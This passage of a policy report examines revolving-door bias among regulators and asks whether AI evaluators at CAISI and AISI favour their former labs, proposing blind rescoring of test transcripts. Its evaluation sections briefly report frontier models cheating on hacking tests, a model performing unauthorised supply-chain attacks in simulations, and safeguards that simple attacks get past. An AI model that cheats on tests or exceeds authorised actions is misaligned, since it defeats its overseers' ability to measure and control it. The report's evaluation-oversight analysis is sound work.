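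To check whether examiners simply favored firms from their hometowns, the researchers used the location of each examiner's university, which the examiner had chosen before seeing any patent applications. Former examiners tended to take jobs near their universities, and while at the patent office they had granted more patents to firms near those universities. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern, although hometown loyalty should have affected them too.

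The timing also fits the favours explanation. In years of weak job growth, examiners favoured their future employers by an average of 7.4 points, compared with 16 points in years of strong growth. The state of the economy affects how much an examiner gains by pleasing a firm, but it shouldn't affect how well the examiner understands the firm's work.

The last check is on the patents themselves. If examiners approved these applications because they were good, later inventors should cite them about as often as other patents. But patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations. They were also broader. Examiners usually narrow a patent by making the applicant add qualifying words. Applicants add about 65 words on average to the shortest main claim, but examiners required 11 to 14 fewer from firms that later hired them.

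Favouritism explains all of these results, and without it, each would need a different coincidence to explain it. No single test is conclusive, however, since citations, for instance, are a rough measure of quality. The study also doesn't show that examiners made deals with firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann think tacit understandings are more likely, and note that an examiner may avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job.

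The effect on the patent system as a whole was probably small, because examiners who left for patent practice handled only 7% of the applications, and most of those came from firms that didn't hire them. The other patents they granted received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, which suggests they were good at the job when no potential employer was involved. For that reason, Tabakovic and Wollmann don't conclude that the government should ban examiners from joining law firms. A ban might discourage talented people from becoming examiners, and they can't tell from their data whether that loss would outweigh the benefit.

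### Credit-rating analysts

Rating agencies are private companies, but their analysts do work similar to a regulator's. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the companies they judge sometimes hire them.

Several agencies often rate the same company, so researchers can compare an analyst's ratings with those of other agencies. If she rates her future employer more generously than they do, but agrees with them about other companies, the difference probably comes from her. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but not those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings.

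In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of securitised debt, which is made up of packaged loans. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold such packages, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated. Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected a rating. A separate team made the corrections, so analysts could not hide their own mistakes.

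An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than the average analyst rating similar products was 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks. That might only mean that banks recognise talent, so Kempf also tested whether the prospect of a bank job made the same person work harder. She used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff and, separately, departures by colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year as the analyst but rated different products, since those departures affect the analyst's job prospects but not the difficulty of the analyst's ratings. Both methods suggested that accuracy improved by around 40% when an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation.

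But Kempf also found signs of favouritism. Rating one bank's deals optimistically made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, though optimistic ratings in general did not help analysts get hired. According to the economics site ProMarket, analysts who moved to banks became less accurate about their future employers in their last year at Moody's. Until then, they had normally been as accurate about those employers as about anyone else. Kempf concludes that banning analysts from joining companies they have recently rated would reduce their effort less than banning them from joining any bank.

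These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because in both the favouritism concerns one employer and appears late, while the rest of the work is good. It's uncertain how well this applies to government, because a regulator, unlike a rating agency, can't lose customers over a poor reputation.

### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces US securities law, and many of its lawyers later join law firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% had left for private law firms. The study measured how tough the lawyers were by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether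 the lawyers charged the chief executive personally.

Lawyers who later joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm in the middle of the range for specialisation in such cases, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had handled cases with 28% higher damages. Their cases were also about 7% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and about 7% more likely to involve a charge against the chief executive. This fits the idea that law firms want people who have shown they can win. Ability alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, because lawyers who left for other kinds of law firm did not have the same record.

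The researchers also looked for leniency in six situations where it should be most tempting, and found a few signs of it. Criminal proceedings were less likely when a lawyer who later joined a specialist firm worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials. Damages were lower when the defending law firms employed more former SEC lawyers, which could reflect friendship or inside knowledge. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to charge a chief executive. But with six situations and three measures of toughness, chance would produce about one such result, and most of the other tests showed no leniency. No lawyer in the sample joined a firm he had opposed in court.

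The study's main weakness is that it only covers what happens after the SEC files charges. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could do so more quietly by not opening a case, and the SEC doesn't publish the cases it drops. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accepted the findings but said the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached court. deHaan and colleagues tried to test for this indirectly using cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly ignore. They found no extra leniency in those cases, but that is little evidence about the cases nobody heard of.

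### Bank regulators

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They compared the number of people entering and leaving these agencies with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, which is the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs.

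That is evidence against a simple trade of favours for jobs, and it fits the regulatory schooling explanation. When enforcement rises, banks need people who understand the rules, and regulators have just had a lot of practice applying them. In related work, Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors who rated banks more harshly left for the private sector at higher rates.

Neither result rules out favouritism by individuals. During a strict year, a bank could still hire the one examiner who had gone easy on it, and statewide totals wouldn't show it. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve" and leave open whether bias exists at a more detailed level.

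Their evidence on keeping staff is firmer. Of people who started in bank regulation in 1988, about 88% stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner. The same researchers warned in *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015) that limiting moves to industry without changing other incentives could make it even harder for regulators to attract and keep talented people.

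### What do companies gain by hiring former regulators?

Researchers can also study the companies that hire former regulators, rather than the officials' decisions. If hiring a former regulator leads to lighter treatment, the company should face fewer enforcement actions or smaller fines.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines senior appointments at US financial companies from 2001 to 2015. On the day a company announced that it was hiring a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors evidently valued these appointments, but the value could have come from either the former regulators' influence or their expertise.

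The companies' later behaviour suggests that they hired former regulators for their expertise. In the quarter after the appointment, the company-specific part of a company's share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. Its borrowing also fell relative to its size. Neither change occurred when companies hired executives with no regulatory experience, or former regulators from an agency that didn't oversee them. The former regulators may have made these companies more careful. Or the companies may have already decided to take fewer risks, perhaps because a regulator told them to, and hired someone to help.

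Shive and Forster found little evidence that companies faced fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after appointing a former regulator. They could only count public actions, so they conclude that any trade of favours is "not flagrant". Their data would not show a private warning that a supervisor decided not to send. The study also covers senior executives, whose value to a company may differ a lot from that of a junior examiner. Such appointments are common, and *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites their finding that 31% of 994 listed financial companies had a director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator.

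### People who come from industry

Most of the people in these studies moved from government to industry. There is little evidence about moves in the other direction, such as a frontier lab researcher joining a government testing body.

The best direct test is a small part of the SEC study. deHaan and colleagues identified the lawyer's earlier career in 195 lawyer-case pairings. In 141 of these, the lawyer came from a private law firm. These lawyers were neither more lenient nor tougher than the others, and it made no difference whether their old firms often defended clients against the SEC.

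This is mildly reassuring, but a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate bias. The study also didn't test whether lawyers went easier on their former firms' clients, the closest equivalent to an evaluator testing her old lab's model. And these recruits came from law firms that represent many companies, so they had less reason to feel loyal to any one defendant than someone who had spent years building its products.

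Two older studies of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, did find that commissioners who had worked in the industry supported its interests more often (Gormley 1979; Cohen 1986). But as Dal Bó (2006) pointed out, it is hard to separate the effect of a commissioner's old job from that of party politics. A president who favours the industry may appoint people who share that view, some of whom have worked in it. Grace and Phillips (2008) studied the jobs state insurance commissioners held before and after office, and found no evidence that consumers in states with regulated prices paid more than those in states with competitive markets.

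Bias that comes from a shared outlook may be difficult to detect. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and propose looking elsewhere. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they worry that the heads of the SEC's divisions may bring cultural biases with them. If all of an agency's leaders share the industry's assumptions, comparing them with one another will not reveal the bias.

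Many senior regulators also move between government and industry more than once, as Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2024) trace in detail in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*. A regulator counted in a study as leaving for industry may have come from industry, so old loyalties and hopes of a new job are hard to separate.

Researchers could settle much of this by reversing the patent study's method to test how officials treat their former employers. They would need officials from many different companies, work assigned more or less at random, and a record of how each official treated a former employer compared with everyone else. Patent examiners are poorly suited to such a study because most join the office straight from university. No published study seems to have done this for any regulator.

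### Do shares and cooling-off periods change behaviour?

There appears to be no study of whether regulatory staff who keep shares in a company treat it differently from colleagues who have sold theirs. One reason is that conflict rules usually bar staff who hold shares from decisions about the company, so there are few decisions to compare.

The closest evidence comes from research on outside advisers. In 2014 the health researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied votes on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. Members whose only financial tie was to the company that made the drug were more likely to vote for it. Members who also had ties to competing companies showed no such bias. This suggests that a tie to a single company is more likely to bias advisers than ties to several competitors, but the main result combines shares with consulting fees and other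 payments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of owning shares.

There is better evidence that officials care about cooling-off periods. The one-year US ban on contacting a former department applies only above a pay threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used the pay records of 22 million federal employees to test whether people avoided crossing it. In 35 agencies, an unusually large number of employees earned just below the threshold. The researchers estimate that 31% of staff in those agencies were holding their pay down, for example by turning down promotions, and that this cost them about $11,000 each.

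The SEC provides a convincing check. Its staff were exempt from the threshold until 2013 and began to cluster below it only after the exemption ended. This is hard to explain except as an effort to avoid the ban.

It is less clear that the ban makes anyone a stricter regulator. Agencies where staff clustered below the threshold issued fewer rules, and the rules cost companies less to follow, as the favours explanation predicts. But these agencies differ from others in many ways, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge could explain the lighter rules. In their economic model, abolishing the ban would increase recruitment by 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. Both estimates are small and depend on the model's assumptions. The ban restricts only contact with the government, so the study can't show what would happen if officials had to wait a year before starting the job.

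Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite research that found other cooling-off rules had little effect on public utility commissioners or state legislators but a significant effect on congressional staff.

### Which jobs carry the most risk?

The revolving door seems to do harm in some jobs but not in others. Nobody has varied the features of a job to see which ones cause bias, so the pattern in the table comes from comparing a few studies that also differ in other ways.

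| Job | Individual discretion | How visible good work is | Who hires them | Evidence on bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | High; supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny | Low; citations take years to build up | Law firms whose applications they decide | Clear favouritism towards future employers |
| Rating analyst | Moderate; other agencies rate many of the same companies | High; later corrections show mistakes | Banks and companies they rate | Some favouritism, mostly late; accurate overall |
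| SEC trial lawyer | Moderate once a case is in court | High; results are public | Law firms, but none they had opposed in the sample | Mostly tougher; a few signs of leniency |

Discretion matters because a favour is easy to do if nobody checks the decision. Patent supervisors have a reason not to overturn junior examiners' approvals, because doing so slows down the unit and they have targets to meet. An SEC lawyer who asked for suspiciously low damages would do so in a public court and in front of colleagues, since cases in the sample had more than two SEC lawyers on average. SEC lawyers have more freedom earlier, when the agency decides whether to investigate, but researchers can't observe that stage.

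People have a reason to do good work when prospective employers can judge its quality. Banks could see which Moody's analysts had been accurate, so accuracy helped an analyst's career. When a patent examiner rejects a bad application, the law firm that filed it knows immediately that she was difficult, but she gets little credit for the rejection if she leaves after three years, because nobody will know for some time that the application was bad.

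The number of possible employers also matters. An official who could work for any of several hundred companies has little to gain from pleasing one of them. If there are only a handful, as with frontier labs, each is worth pleasing, and the official may end up judging all of them. Patent examiners were lenient towards firms that might have hired them as well as those that did. An official who was equally lenient towards every possible employer would show no favouritism in a comparison between companies, so researchers could detect this leniency only by comparing her with colleagues who did not want such a job.

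## Are AI evaluations biased towards evaluators' former employers?

Outsiders can't currently tell whether evaluations are biased towards evaluators' former employers, and it is unclear whether anyone inside CAISI or AISI has checked. Evaluators make enough judgement calls to move a result in either direction, and their published reports don't show who made each one. There is better evidence that evaluators are under a different pressure because they need the labs' cooperation to test the most advanced models. This also affects evaluators who have never worked at a lab.

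### How judgement calls change a result

The choice of tests can greatly affect an evaluation's result. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set of tests. It scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

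CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so its staff could not later pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. But they still had to choose which tests to include and how to weight them. They weighted five subjects equally, including mathematics, where all four models in the comparison scored at least 90%. Other weights would have been just as defensible and might have produced a different estimate of DeepSeek's lag.

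Evaluators also decide how hard to try to get the best out of a model. A model that fails a task may succeed with more time or a better prompt. Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's observation that AISI got better results from Anthropic's Mythos model the more it spent running it. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), another Chinese model scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that its developer had supplied. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested, and acknowledged that it had probably underestimated them slightly.

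The number of attempts can change a test's result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in joint testing by the two institutes, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. If the model's true success rate is one in ten, an evaluator who stopped after five attempts would see no successes 59% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). She could then honestly report that the model had never completed the attack. A biased evaluator might, without noticing, try one more prompt on a model she expects to break and stop early on one whose builders she trusts.

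Next, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a pass. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. An evaluator could call the safeguards fairly good by giving more weight to the first result, or useless by giving more weight to the second. CAISI called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

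Cheating by models creates a similar problem. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). When evaluators find a cheat in a transcript, the record of what a model did during a test, they have to decide whether to count the task as solved, failed or void.

Some scores also vary for reasons other than bias. In its report of 8 July 2026, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks. Two weeks later, the joint report on Kimi K3 listed GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same test. Kimi K3 scored 32%, so it ranks above GLM-5.2 either way, but a small personal bias would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation of this size.

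Finally, evaluators can summarise the same findings in quite different ways. UK AISI and CAISI opened their report on Kimi K3 with the finding that it performed "significantly below" the best models. Further down, they concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. Both statements are accurate, but an official who read only the opening would probably worry less. The evaluators also may not control all of the wording. NIST's announcement of an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models included a political promise that the Commerce Department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI".

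### Did CAISI stop publishing?

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. The Journal's story, which Gizmodo relayed in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. The order of 2 June asked three other officials, including the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It let the NSA director decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, according to Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible.

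CAISI published more evaluations after the reported instruction. NIST's list of the centre's work includes later reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the GLM-5.3 assessment came out on 17 September. ABC News therefore overstated the change when it said in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

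The claim holds up much better for American models. None of the evaluations listed since June was of an American model, though they include several for comparison. The last published evaluation of an American model appears to be a joint test with AISI during the Biden administration. If so, the June instruction may have changed less than the headlines suggested, because CAISI already published very little about American models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the public has seen only a handful.

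CAISI has also dropped censorship and propaganda from its latest public reports on Chinese models, according to a complaint to the commerce secretary from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China. The administration's own AI plan had asked for such findings. In a possible earlier case, about 40 researchers spent two days in October 2024 attacking AI systems in a NIST exercise and found 139 new ways to break them. The results were never published, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*).

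None of these accounts suggests that an evaluator hid a result to help a former employer. People well above the evaluators apparently made the decisions. But unpublished results matter here because they would include the results of a biased test of an American model.

### What would bias look like?

The complaints made in 2026 are about secrecy and politics. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the White House's testing framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that keeping even the evaluation criteria secret undermines the framework's credibility.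 Khanna mentions past employment in his letter, but only in connection with the removal of Collin Burns as CAISI's director, which is a dispute about an appointment rather than a test result.

A proper check for bias would have to look for several kinds. A former employee might favour her old lab out of loyalty, or be too harsh on it because of a grudge or to show colleagues that she is independent. She could also treat her old lab fairly but be too harsh on its rivals. If two former employees of the same lab are biased in opposite directions, averaging their assessments could hide both biases.

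It's also not obvious which result helps a lab. If a model scores highly on hacking, the lab can advertise how capable it is, but the government may restrict its export. A friendly evaluator might therefore want a high or a low score, depending on what she thinks the lab needs. Tests of safeguards are easier to interpret, because almost every lab wants its safeguards to look strong.

Bias against a former employer's rivals may be the most relevant kind for CAISI's public work. Its reports compare Chinese models with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so any evaluator who used to work at either company is comparing a former employer's product with a competitor's. Readers can allow for possible bias when a company does the comparison itself. For example, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never succeeded against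 safeguarded Claude models. They may well be right, and readers know who employs them, but readers of a CAISI report don't know where its evaluators used to work.

Some evidence is reassuring. CAISI reproduced some of the Chinese developers' own scores to make sure it had set up their models correctly. CAISI and AISI also separately concluded that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were close to those of Opus 4.6, though AISI put it further behind on longer simulated attacks. That agreement is unlikely to result from an error by one evaluator, but it could result from a bias common to both institutes, since both have drawn staff from the same few American companies.

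### Depending on the labs for access

Evaluators can have a reason to go easy on a lab even without a personal tie to it. To measure a closed model's full capabilities, CAISI and the AI Security Institute (AISI) test versions with some of the company's safeguards switched off, which only the company can supply. The company also decides which version to send. AISI says it got access to a newer version of Mythos Preview after publishing its first results, and then reported new ones.

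A company can also refuse to submit a model for testing. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not get to test either company's new models. A company may skip a test because its launch is rushed, so a refusal isn't proof of retaliation for a harsh report. But AISI's staff now know that access can stop, and could reasonably wonder whether another harsh report will make that more likely.

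If this worries them, it doesn't show much in what they publish. Three days after Kelly's article, AISI released *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI had tested the OpenAI model before its release and found that it carried out unauthorised attacks, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The Star reported in May that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. OpenAI evidently kept cooperating to some extent, because AISI's December report covers the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with its hacking safeguards disabled. The main reason for caution is that outsiders can't check whether AISI's private findings are harsher than the published ones.

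The evidence on CAISI is harder to interpret. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have been more lenient, but it also has less than a third of AISI's staff, and it may have found flaws that the companies fixed without mentioning CAISI. When CAISI helped OpenAI and Anthropic improve their security in 2025, NIST referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details, so the companies decided how to describe their own weaknesses.

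CAISI's focus on Chinese models could reflect its dependence on American labs, since its staff can download open-weight Chinese models and criticise them without anyone's permission. But it could also reflect the administration's policy of competing with China, and the White House had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Outsiders have no good way to separate these explanations.

CAISI may also need the labs' political support. ABC News reported that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and backing. OpenAI may simply value competent testing, but such a small agency has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that lobbies for it. Private testers are probably under more pressure than either institute, because the developer often picks them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims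 about AI still rest entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors they choose.

If evaluators are biased because their institute depends on labs for access to models, everyone there should be somewhat lenient with every lab that supplies them, whereas bias from personal ties should make colleagues disagree about the same lab depending on where they used to work. Making evaluators sell shares or recusing former employees does not reduce the institute's need for access. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position, at least in principle, because it can compel a company to give it access.

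### Why the public record can't settle it

The simplest study would compare how often evaluators with and without ties to the developer reported something adverse. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know who did the tests. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits the work to the "Cyber and Autonomous Systems team" and names no individual. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 carries only the names of the centre and its parent agency.

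Suppose both institutes published every name and every result. There would still be too few evaluations. The British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in November 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*), so 30 is a reasonable number for a worked example. The other inputs are assumptions:

- evaluators with ties to the developer did 15 of the evaluations, and evaluators without ties did the other 15
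- about half of all evaluations produce an adverse finding
- the evaluations are independent of one another
- the researcher accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the study's "power") of detecting a real one.

The smallest gap that such a study could reliably detect is approximately:

smallest gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of adverse findings (0.5) and n is the number of evaluations in each group (15). The 5% risk and the 80% power give 1.96 and 0.84, which sum to 2.8. The result is 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.51, or about 51 percentage points.

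The study could be expected to detect a bias only if one group reported problems in about 76% of its evaluations and the other in about 25%. A bias that large would probably be obvious to everyone in the office. The study would almost certainly miss a 10-point bias, which could matter a lot to a company waiting to launch a model.

| Total evaluations, split evenly | Smallest gap the study could reliably detect |
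|---|---|
| 30 | 51 points |
| 40 | 44 points |
| 100 | 28 points |
| 200 | 20 points |
| 800 | 10 points |

The assumptions are generous. Several people usually work on an evaluation, so many tests would involve evaluators both with and without ties. An even split is also unlikely, because few tests would pair a developer with its own former employee. And if AISI has found major gaps in every leading model, nearly all of its evaluations are adverse by that definition, so the results barely vary. A finer measure, such as the hours it took to break the safeguards, would work better.

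More data would not solve the problem that evaluators may not be assigned to models at random. A manager may give a lab's model to a former employee of that lab because the evaluator knows where its weaknesses are. If the evaluator then finds more flaws than her colleagues do in other models, she could be biased against the lab, better at the job, or testing a worse model.

### Scoring the same transcripts twice

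A better study would hold the model's behaviour constant and change only what the scorer knows. An institute already has the transcripts for this, because automated attacks on safeguards produce thousands of them. NIST also describes AI tools that CAISI has built to search past transcripts for cheating.

The institute would take transcripts that its evaluators had already scored and remove the developer's name, the model's name and anything else that identifies either. It would mix transcripts from several companies' models and have other evaluators score them by the same rules. The researchers would then compare the two sets of scores.

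Suppose a former employee of Lab A originally scored transcripts from Lab A and its rivals. The table gives invented figures for the share of transcripts each scorer marked as a serious failure.

| Developer | Her original score, developer known | Repeat score, developer hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 30% | 40% | 10 points more lenient |
| Rival labs | 43% | 45% | 2 points more lenient |

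She is slightly more lenient than the other scorers in general, which may just be her style, but the extra 8 points apply only to her old lab, Lab A. If she had been fair to Lab A but harsh on its rivals, the difference would have appeared in the second row instead. This design can therefore distinguish favoring her old lab from being harsh on its rivals, which a simple comparison of her scores can't do.

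This study needs far less testing than the first one. If the original and repeat scorers disagree on 20% of transcripts, the researchers would need about 315 transcripts from Lab A and 315 from its rivals to detect a 10-point difference with the same 80% power. The formula is n = 2 × 2.8² × 0.2 ÷ 0.1², where 0.2 is the rate of disagreement and 0.1 is the difference. The required number would be higher, because transcripts from one attack often resemble each other. The study would also need several former employees of each lab, because results from one person wouldn't show how former employees score in general.

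Expertise could still explain some of the gap. A former Lab A engineer may recognise that a frightening answer is technically useless, while a scorer from elsewhere marks it as a serious failure. To check this, the researchers could wait a few months and have her score the same transcripts with the lab's name removed. Her expertise would be the same both times, so if she scored more strictly without the name, it probably influenced her original scores.

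The masking may not always hide the developer. Models have recognisable styles, and a former employee may recognise her old lab's refusal messages because she wrote some of them. After scoring, the researchers should ask each scorer to guess the developer and check whether the results hold for transcripts where the guess was wrong. They would also need scorers with the right clearance, since some transcripts contain working instructions for weapons or attacks.

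Repeat scoring can only detect bias in how people read a transcript. If an evaluator gave up early on her former lab's model, no transcript would show the failures she missed. Detecting this would take two teams, one with ties to the lab and one without, attacking the same model separately with the same budget. That roughly doubles the cost of a test, so an institute as small as CAISI could probably afford it only occasionally.

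## Which further safeguards would help?

Some American regulators have stricter rules than any known to apply at CAISI or AISI. Nuclear and drug regulators ban staff from owning shares in the companies they regulate, and some bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they examined. A ban on lab shares is probably the most useful of these to copy, because it would let evaluators test more models. A second person could also rescore part of each test without knowing whose model it was, which would take little work and could catch biases unrelated to shares. Long bans on lab jobs are riskier, since there are so few labs to work for.

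### How two regulators ban shares

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear safety in the United States, publishes an annual list of nuclear companies whose securities certain employees may not own. According to the NRC's *Security Ownership Restrictions*, the ban covers senior staff, more junior staff with regulatory duties, and their spouses and minor children. Employees who must sell can get a certificate of divestiture to defer the tax.

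The rule defines securities to include shares, debt, and both current and "contingent ownership interests" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2009). At a frontier lab, this would probably include restricted stock units that have not yet become shares.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bars its employees, their spouses and their minor children from holding a financial interest in a company that gets 10% or more of its annual sales from products the agency regulates, according to the FDA's *Fact Sheet*. The rule covers many companies, and the FDA's *CDER Hiring Fact Sheet for Prospective Employees* (2023) warns recruits that fluoride toothpaste and dandruff shampoo count as drugs. Some pensions are exempt, as are small holdings of staff who don't have to file a financial disclosure form.

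Both bans apply based on the employee's job, whereas section 208 requires an ethics officer to ask whether each new test could affect one of the employee's holdings. That question seldom comes up if the employee can't own the shares.

No study appears to have measured whether either ban makes decisions fairer. The NRC's stated purpose for its rule is public confidence, a more modest aim. A ban also takes work to run. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Prohibited Security Ownership Process* found the agency's process unclear and ineffective, making staff more likely to break the rule. It recommended clearer responsibilities and annual training.

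### Could CAISI ban lab shares?

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department or NIST already has a comparable rule for CAISI. An agency can add one to its conduct standards if the Office of Government Ethics agrees.

Even without a general ban, 5 CFR 2635.403 lets the department order an individual employee to sell shares if holding them would bar the employee from work central to the job, or if nobody else can readily take over the work. Both conditions seem to fit the CAISI engineer with $400,000 of shares in her old lab. She would normally have 90 days to sell, with more time in cases of unusual hardship, and a lock-up might qualify.

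A general ban on evaluators owning shares in AI labs would let recruits know, before they resign from a lab, that they would have to sell. Once they had sold, they could test rivals' models immediately and their former lab's models after the one-year impartiality period, which would be a large gain for an agency as small as CAISI. The ban would not address friendships, grudges or hopes of a future job.

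CAISI would do better to list companies by name, as the NRC does, than to copy the FDA's sales test. A 10% test might leave out Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind but gets most of its revenue from advertising. The list should include Chinese developers, since CAISI tests their models. The agency would probably have to update the list more than once a year. The rule should exempt broad index funds, as the section 208 exemptions do.

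A ban on owning lab shares might deter early lab employees, but section 208 already keeps them from most frontier testing while they own the shares, so the agency would lose little. The agency could let recruits start before their lock-ups end and give them work that doesn't affect particular companies. The hardest case is a recruit who owns unlisted shares and can't find a buyer.

Part-time advisers also need separate treatment. The NRC's 2026 list of covered positions leaves out most special government employees. Special government employees can't get certificates of divestiture, so a forced sale of assets would cost them more than it costs regular staff.

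### Paying people to sell

The government could compensate recruits for selling their equity in AI labs. This would help only with financial conflicts, and how the government calculated the payment would matter a great deal.

Suppose an engineer sells $2 million of lab shares and leaves the money in cash. The government could later pay her whatever gain she missed, or it could pay her a fixed $200,000 when she sells. The table shows what she would have in each case, before tax.

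| Lab's share price after she joins | She keeps the shares | She sells and is paid for missed gains | She sells and gets a fixed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | $6 million | $6 million | $2.2 million |
| Stays the same | $2 million | $2 million | $2.2 million |
| Halves | $1 million | $2 million | $2.2 million |

Paying an evaluator for gains she missed by selling her shares in a lab would bring back the conflict that the sale removed. She would gain as much as a shareholder if the lab did well, and taxpayers would cover the cost. A fixed payment avoids this conflict because it doesn't depend on how well the lab does.

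Federal agencies can already offer recruitment bonuses of up to 25% of salary for each year of promised service, for up to four years. A recruit with a salary of $195,000 could therefore receive up to $195,000 in total. That would make it easier for many people to sell their stock, but it is small compared with the unvested stock that some recruits forfeit. If CAISI replaced $3 million of unvested stock for each of three recruits, it would spend nearly its whole annual budget.

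Taxpayers may reasonably object to paying bonuses to people who are already rich. Widening the tax relief would be cheaper. Britain could let AISI staff defer capital gains tax when the department tells them to sell shares, and Congress could extend certificates of divestiture to part-time advisers. Both changes would spare people an immediate tax bill caused by the conflict rules, though neither would compensate them for gains they miss if the share price later rises.

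### Longer waits before lab jobs

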